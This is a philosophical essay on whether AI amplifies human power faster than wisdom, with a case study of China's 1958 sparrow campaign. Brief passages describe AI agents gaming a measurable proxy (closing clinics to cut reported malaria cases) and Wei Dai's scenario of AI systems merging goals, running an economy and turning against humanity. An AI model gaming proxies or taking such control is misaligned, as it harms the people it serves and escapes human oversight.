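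There is less evidence on whether these abilities can be trained separately. Developers have clearly improved execution and forecasting faster than the judgment those research agents lacked, but that doesn't show that practical judgment can be trained by itself. It probably can't develop very far without other abilities, because a minister who knows nothing about rivers, for example, has little to apply it to. People may be able to improve each ability without the others, but only up to a point.

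Most of practical judgment doesn't require good aims. A villain can know how reliable a forecast is and when her plan is failing. The exception is seeing which question matters, and here Aristotle's claim that practical wisdom requires virtue has some force. If the agents ask the greedy minister what will happen to the villagers, she will understand the question but treat it as a detail of the plan. People who agree on every fact about her could still disagree about whether this is a failure of judgment or only of her aims, and no experiment would settle it.

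An experiment could test whether better judgment tends to improve people's aims over time. For example, a minister who habitually asks who knows the river best will end up talking to the people who fish in it. She may come to care what happens to them, or she may only learn facts about them, such as where they keep their boats, without changing her aims.

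## Which of the five the worry is about

If wisdom consists of several abilities, some may keep up with people's growing power while others don't. Anyone who makes the amplification argument therefore needs to say which ability is lagging. Each answer leads to a different version of the argument and a different prediction about how things will go wrong.

| What lags behind | Disaster to expect | What would count against it | Remedy |
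|---|---|---|---|
| Execution power of those who restrain others | Authorities decide to stop something but act too late | AI speeds up regulators and defenders as much as the people they oversee | Faster institutions, or slower AI development |
| Factual knowledge | A well-meant plan fails because of a fact nobody checked | Factual mistakes become rarer as fast as they become more costly | Research, surveys, reliable AI answers |
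| Predictive foresight | People know the present facts, but the results surprise them | Forecasts of what large actions will do improve as fast as the actions grow | Better forecasts, and trials where forecasts are poor |
| Practical judgment | People ignore sound warnings or persist with a failing plan | People with AI advice heed good warnings more often and stop bad plans sooner | Advisers who can delay a plan, rules that halt it automatically |
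| Goodness of ends | A plan works as intended and hurts people | Deliberate harm does not rise as more people gain power | Limits on who gets power and on what AI will do for them |

A remedy for one version can make another worse. Accurate forecasts, for example, help a malevolent health minister as well as a well-meaning one.

### What four authors are worried about

*Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, answers a hopeful book about science by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell says science lets the holders of power "realize their purposes more fully", which is a gain if their purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. He thought their purposes were mostly evil at the time, and that science was therefore doing harm. He attributes this to human instincts, which suit an older way of life. A wolf needs a fierce hunger because food is scarce,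 but a dog that inherits this hunger overeats when food is plentiful. People have likewise kept their taste for power and rivalry, while science has given them far more means to indulge it.

This is the version about bad ends, but Russell soon shifts to another. In his next paragraph he says that passions distort people's view of their own interests, so that someone who wants to injure others persuades himself that it will benefit him. He gives the example of early Quaker shopkeepers who thought haggling dishonest and charged fixed prices. Customers found this so convenient that the Quakers grew rich. Other shopkeepers could have copied them out of greed, but none was shrewd enough. They lacked good judgment, which would have made them richer without making them kinder.

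Earlier in the essay, Russell instead blames a lack of coordination. He says the harm from science comes almost wholly from its having organised economies within nations but not between them. This explanation fits his proposed remedy best. He hoped for a world government, although he expected somebody to impose it by force and thought it would be cruel at first.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that America had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", which includes deciding "what our purposes are to be". He describes an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. The engineer has lost sight of what a piano is for, though he isn't wicked. His mistake is partly a fault in his aims and partly a failure to see which question matters.

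Wiener illustrates another worry with *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The father's goal was reasonable, but he had not ruled out a terrible way of achieving it. Wiener also feared that a few people would use machines to control everyone else. More know-what might have helped the father, but it would not stop people who have already decided to seek control.

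In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano is concerned with goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but trial and error won't show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. His other examples include reducing reported crimes versus actually preventing crime. Machine learning lets people test a huge number of strategies, so it helps them most with goals they can measure quickly. In the malaria programme, agents told to reduce the number of reported cases could treat the sick or close the clinics that send in the reports.

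Christiano's version therefore starts from uneven execution power, and it takes practical judgment to notice when a measure no longer tracks what people care about. He attributes the problem to a failure to build AI that tries to do what its users want, so part of it lies outside the amplification argument. But he also says that AI will strengthen institutions' existing preference for measurable goals, and that can happen even if the AI does exactly what they ask.

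In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the University of Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a faster problem-solver could be "superhuman" without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence. She thinks that calling such systems superhuman encourages people to undervalue these qualities in themselves. If she is right, the gap between people's power and their wisdom could widen because their wisdom shrinks, as well as because their power grows. Good forecasting scores are not evidence against her view, since she doesn't deny that machines calculate well. Researchers could test her claim by checking whether people who hear an AI system described as superhuman defer to it more readily, or think less about whom a decision affects.

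### Supplying one quality at a time

We can find out which version fits a disaster by imagining that one missing quality had been present, with the others unchanged, and asking whether the disaster would still have happened. If the ignorant minister had known about the river fish, she would not have sprayed. Telling the greedy minister about the fish would have changed nothing, because she wanted them dead.

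The test can give more than one answer. If a minister doesn't know about the fish and also skips the trial, either a survey or a trial might have saved the villages. The test can also seem to give no answer. Suppose a minister plans to drive the villagers out by poisoning their fish, and would have killed the same fish by accident if she had meant well. Neither better aims nor better knowledge alone would save the villagers, but both together would. So we have to try pairs of qualities as well as single ones.

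We also have to say who gains the quality, because what a junior biologist knows doesn't help if the minister doesn't believe him.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. He listed sparrows with flies, mosquitoes and rats as four pests for the country to eliminate within seven years. In 1958 millions of people began destroying nests and eggs, and banging pots so that the birds could not land and died of exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. But sparrows also eat insects that damage crops, and feed them to their young. In spring and summer, insects can make up 70 to 80 per cent of a fledgling's diet.

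Insects spread across the countryside in 1959. China was entering a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people by the end of 1961.

*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the loss of the sparrows contributed. Nobody had counted the birds beforehand, so the researchers used conditions such as temperature, rainfall and soil to score how well each county suited sparrows. They then compared changes in harvests across counties. Where suitability was one standard deviation higher, rice harvests fell by an extra 5.3 per cent and wheat harvests by an extra 8.7 per cent. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less vulnerable to these pests, did better in the more suitable counties, probably because farmers switched to them.

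Death rates also rose more in the half of counties that suited sparrows best, from an average of 12.3 per thousand a year in 1954–57 to 21.2 in 1958–61, compared with a rise from 11.8 to 17.9 in the other half. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the killing of the sparrows.

These figures come from a working paper, and there are no systematic records of insect outbreaks to check them against. The campaign was also part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise China and collectivise its farms, which disrupted agriculture in many other ways. Frank and colleagues allow for several of these, including steel production and the loss of livestock, and they find that an area's suitability for sparrows had no relation to its harvests before the campaign. Even if their estimate of two million deaths is right,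 that is only 4 to 12 per cent of the famine's total. Sparing the sparrows would not have prevented the famine, so the test should be applied only to the additional loss caused by killing them.

Better knowledge might have prevented it, but some people already had that knowledge. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned Mao that the Prussian king Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, then suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import more birds. But Zhu also called for more research into the sparrow's overall costs and benefits. In November 1959 the Academy's party secretary wrote Mao a report with detailed data on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 Mao called off the killing. The facts may have persuaded him, but by then insects had stripped the trees bare in many major cities, so he may have been reacting to the damage.

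Someone who knew what sparrows eat would still have had to predict how the harvest would change without them. Frank and colleagues think people can't foresee such effects accurately without some trial and error. Even with no more knowledge or foresight than he had, Mao could have shown good judgment by taking the scientists' opposition as a reason to try the plan in a few counties first. A summer or two would probably have revealed the problem, and his deadline left time for that.

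Practical judgment therefore passes the test, and knowledge or foresight might pass too if Mao had believed what his scientists told him. A VoxDev article about the study gives two of these diagnoses. It attributes the catastrophe to "the failure to anticipate second-order effects" and also calls the episode a warning about campaigns that override scientific consensus.

It is harder to say whether the leaders' priorities were also at fault. During the famine, the state raised grain quotas more in counties that suited sparrows. Frank and colleagues see this as a sign that the government sincerely expected larger harvests there. If so, it wanted more grain and was wrong about how to get it. But the state kept collecting grain while people starved, and it did not properly adjust the quotas to the losses until 1961. Deaths fell that year, when the government began sending grain to the countryside.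 Leaders might have sent it sooner if they had cared more about villagers' lives than grain targets, or if they had had accurate figures, since local officials had been distorting their statistics to meet national targets.

The lost harvests and the deaths may therefore need different explanations. A trial in a few counties could have saved much of the grain. After the insects came, kinder priorities or honest statistics could still have saved many of the people. Historians would need to know what Mao made of Zhu's warning to choose between ignorance, ignored advice and bad priorities. He may have thought it was false, thought it was true but unimportant, or not seriously considered it.

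The campaign also illustrates Christiano's worry about measurement. Provincial newspapers published counts of dead sparrows, which officials had reasons to inflate, but no one could measure how much grain living sparrows were saving.

### The objection that AI will make people wiser

An official today could ask an AI system what sparrows eat and get an answer in less than a minute, and could also ask for a forecast. This suggests an objection to the whole amplification argument. If AI improves people's wisdom along with their power, the second premise may be false.

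Owen Cotton-Barratt, who launched AI Impacts' 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom, makes a case for this possibility. People tend to choose better when they understand an issue and have good advice. Advanced AI will put them in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations that human thinkers may not be able to work through quickly enough. At some point, good choices will probably depend on how far people have automated high-quality thinking. Cotton-Barratt doesn't assume that this automation will come in time. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), he and Lizka Vaintrob propose speeding up the development of particular tools, such as those for forecasting and for negotiating agreements, so that they arrive early enough to help.

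In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong proposes something more ambitious. Some researchers expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Leong suggests aiming instead for a *wisdom explosion*, preferably in a group of organisations where people and AI systems improve together. He argues that wisdom helps people acquire more of it, because wiser people are better at telling who gives good advice and which assumptions to question. He also thinks a wisdom explosion might not require the most powerful models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest.

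Gains in wisdom could lead to further gains in this way and still level off. Suppose the first round of AI advice makes a group 1 unit wiser, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. If *r* is 0.8, the total gain approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units. It grows without limit only if *r* is at least 1. Leong gives good reasons to think that *r* is more than zero, but they don't show that it is as high as 1.

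Leong also thinks a wisdom explosion would be safer than an intelligence explosion. He expects reckless people to be less interested in wisdom, less able to set off a wisdom explosion and less likely to know what to do with the result. This makes misuse less likely, but it weakens the objection, because reckless people's lack of wisdom is the most dangerous. Leong recognises this difficulty and says a very capable system could help such people work out what to ask, but "they might just ignore it". He hopes that some of them would come to see their own foolishness, and that responsible people could use the same tools to persuade others without manipulating them.

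### How the objection fares against each version

The objection is strong against the versions of the worry about facts and foresight. AI forecasters have probably caught up with the best human ones, and they cost far less. But the objection is incomplete, because AI seems worse at predicting the effects of an intervention, and errors still have to fall as fast as AI raises the stakes.

A good forecast also doesn't help someone who has framed the problem wrongly. AI Impacts summarises Laine's view that AI simulations could help people with strategy, but that AI seems unlikely to fix mistakes that come from a wrong paradigm. Suppose a sparrow ate 2 kilograms of grain a year, and an official asked how much grain the country would save by killing two billion of them. The answer, 4 million tonnes, would be correct but would leave out the insects that sparrows also eat. A good AI adviser might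 mention the insects without being asked, but it would then be supplying judgment as well as a calculation.

The objection is weaker against the version about judgment. Mao already had an adviser who raised the right question, and Mao overruled him. An AI adviser could explain its reasoning more patiently than a busy biologist and answer every follow-up question, which would help a principal who was willing to listen. It may help less if wisdom is hard to put into words, as Laine thinks much of it is. Manley asks whether we want people to trust systems whose apparently deep insights come without transparent reasoning. A principal who couldn't see the reasoning could judge the advice only by the system's track record.

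The objection is weakest when the worry is about bad ends. In 1924, Russell imagined a similar remedy, in which a secret society of physiologists kidnaps the world's rulers and injects them with a substance that makes them benevolent. He says the physiologists would have to take it themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making soldiers more ferocious. He concludes that even if we knew how to produce kindness, we would not do it unless we were already kind.

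Russell overstates this, since people who are fairly kind often want to be kinder, and parents try to raise kind children. But his point applies to the greedy minister, who would not choose an AI system that made her care more about others. Forcing it on her would require power over her, and whoever had that power could misuse it.

Restraining people with bad aims is more practical than reforming them. AI could help, for example, by detecting a new disease early or by refusing a harmful order. This would increase the execution power of people who protect others, or limit that of people who threaten them, without improving anyone's aims. AI could also speed up slow governments if they adopt it, which would answer the version of the worry about execution power.

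The amplification argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about ends, and it is also strong as a claim about judgment. As a claim about facts or ordinary forecasts, it gets weaker as AI improves.

### Who becomes wiser, and when

Even if AI eventually improves judgment as much as it increases power, the power may come first. Suppose a society normally has a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster it can't recover from, but a 10 per cent chance in years when its power exceeds its judgment. The total risk over this dangerous period is about 27 per cent if it lasts three years and 10 per cent if it lasts one. People could shorten the period by building tools for better decisions sooner, as Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob propose, or by delaying the most dangerous capabilities.

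Some people expect the dangerous period to be short. In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would largely undo harms such as social media companies manipulating users for clicks. Christiano says there that he thinks people will most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. But a company that profits from manipulation may not want to undo it, however good its AI advice is.

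The benefits therefore depend on who adopts the new tools. Suppose a group of principals does 100 units of harm a year, and nine in ten of them adopt an adviser that prevents all the harm they would have done. If all the principals were equally harmful, 10 units remain. If the one in ten who refuse were causing 80 units, 80 remain, even though the adoption rate is the same.

People who do adopt a tool may not use it as its designers intended. Russell observed that scientists who propose a reform tend to imagine people like themselves running it, but in practice average officials run it. A researcher might design an adviser to raise difficult questions, and a hurried ministry might then tell it to limit its reports to one page and recommend approval.

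### Failures between people

In all five versions, the problem is a fault in the principal, whoever gives the orders. On a rival view, each principal may be wise enough, and the harm comes from how their separate choices combine. Russell compares competing businesses to football teams. Two teams would score far more goals if they took turns scoring, but they don't take turns because each wants to win.

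Suppose two ministries share a river. A ministry gains 3 units by spraying, but each ministry loses 2 units whenever either one sprays, because the spray kills fish. Each ministry is therefore 1 unit better off if it sprays, whatever the other does. But when both spray, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1. Both may foresee this perfectly and still spray. If AI makes spraying ten times as effective and ten times as damaging, each loses 10 units instead of 1.

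Better ends would solve this problem, because a ministry that counted its neighbour's losses as its own would see that spraying causes 4 units of loss and only 3 of gain. But good ends aren't always enough. Suppose that ten well-meaning ministries can each release a modified mosquito that would spread to all their rivers. The release would be a mistake, and each ministry has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If AI advice halved every ministry's chance of error, the risk would still be 40 per cent. If each ministry's chance of error stayed at 10 per cent but they agreed to release the mosquito only when at least six of them were in favour, the risk would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

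The counterfactual test can therefore include a sixth candidate. We leave everybody's knowledge, judgment and aims as they were, give them a reliable way to share information and keep agreements, and ask whether the disaster still happens. The sparrow campaign might have gone better under those conditions. Biologists knew what sparrows ate, farmers could see the insects, and local officials could tell how bad the harvests were, but an official who honestly reported a poor harvest would have been admitting that he had missed his target while others claimed to have met theirs.

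Still, people have to see the need for an agreement and want to keep it, so coordination partly depends on judgment and ends. Russell thought businesses failed to combine because their owners enjoyed the rivalry too much. Leong expects the spread of AI to start an arms race that rewards recklessness, because responsible people need time to work out how to act wisely. This is one reason he wants organisations to work together to build tools for wisdom.

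AI may make coordination easier, but this could create new dangers. Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion of Christiano's essay, suggests that AI systems could merge their goals and so avoid many of the difficulties people face in working together. A country that let one AI run its whole economy might outcompete the others, and that AI might then turn against humanity. Advice from AI could also weaken the protection a vote provides. If all ten ministries ask the same system about the mosquito and follow its advice, a 10 per cent chance that the system is wrong becomes a 10 per cent chance that they all vote for the release.
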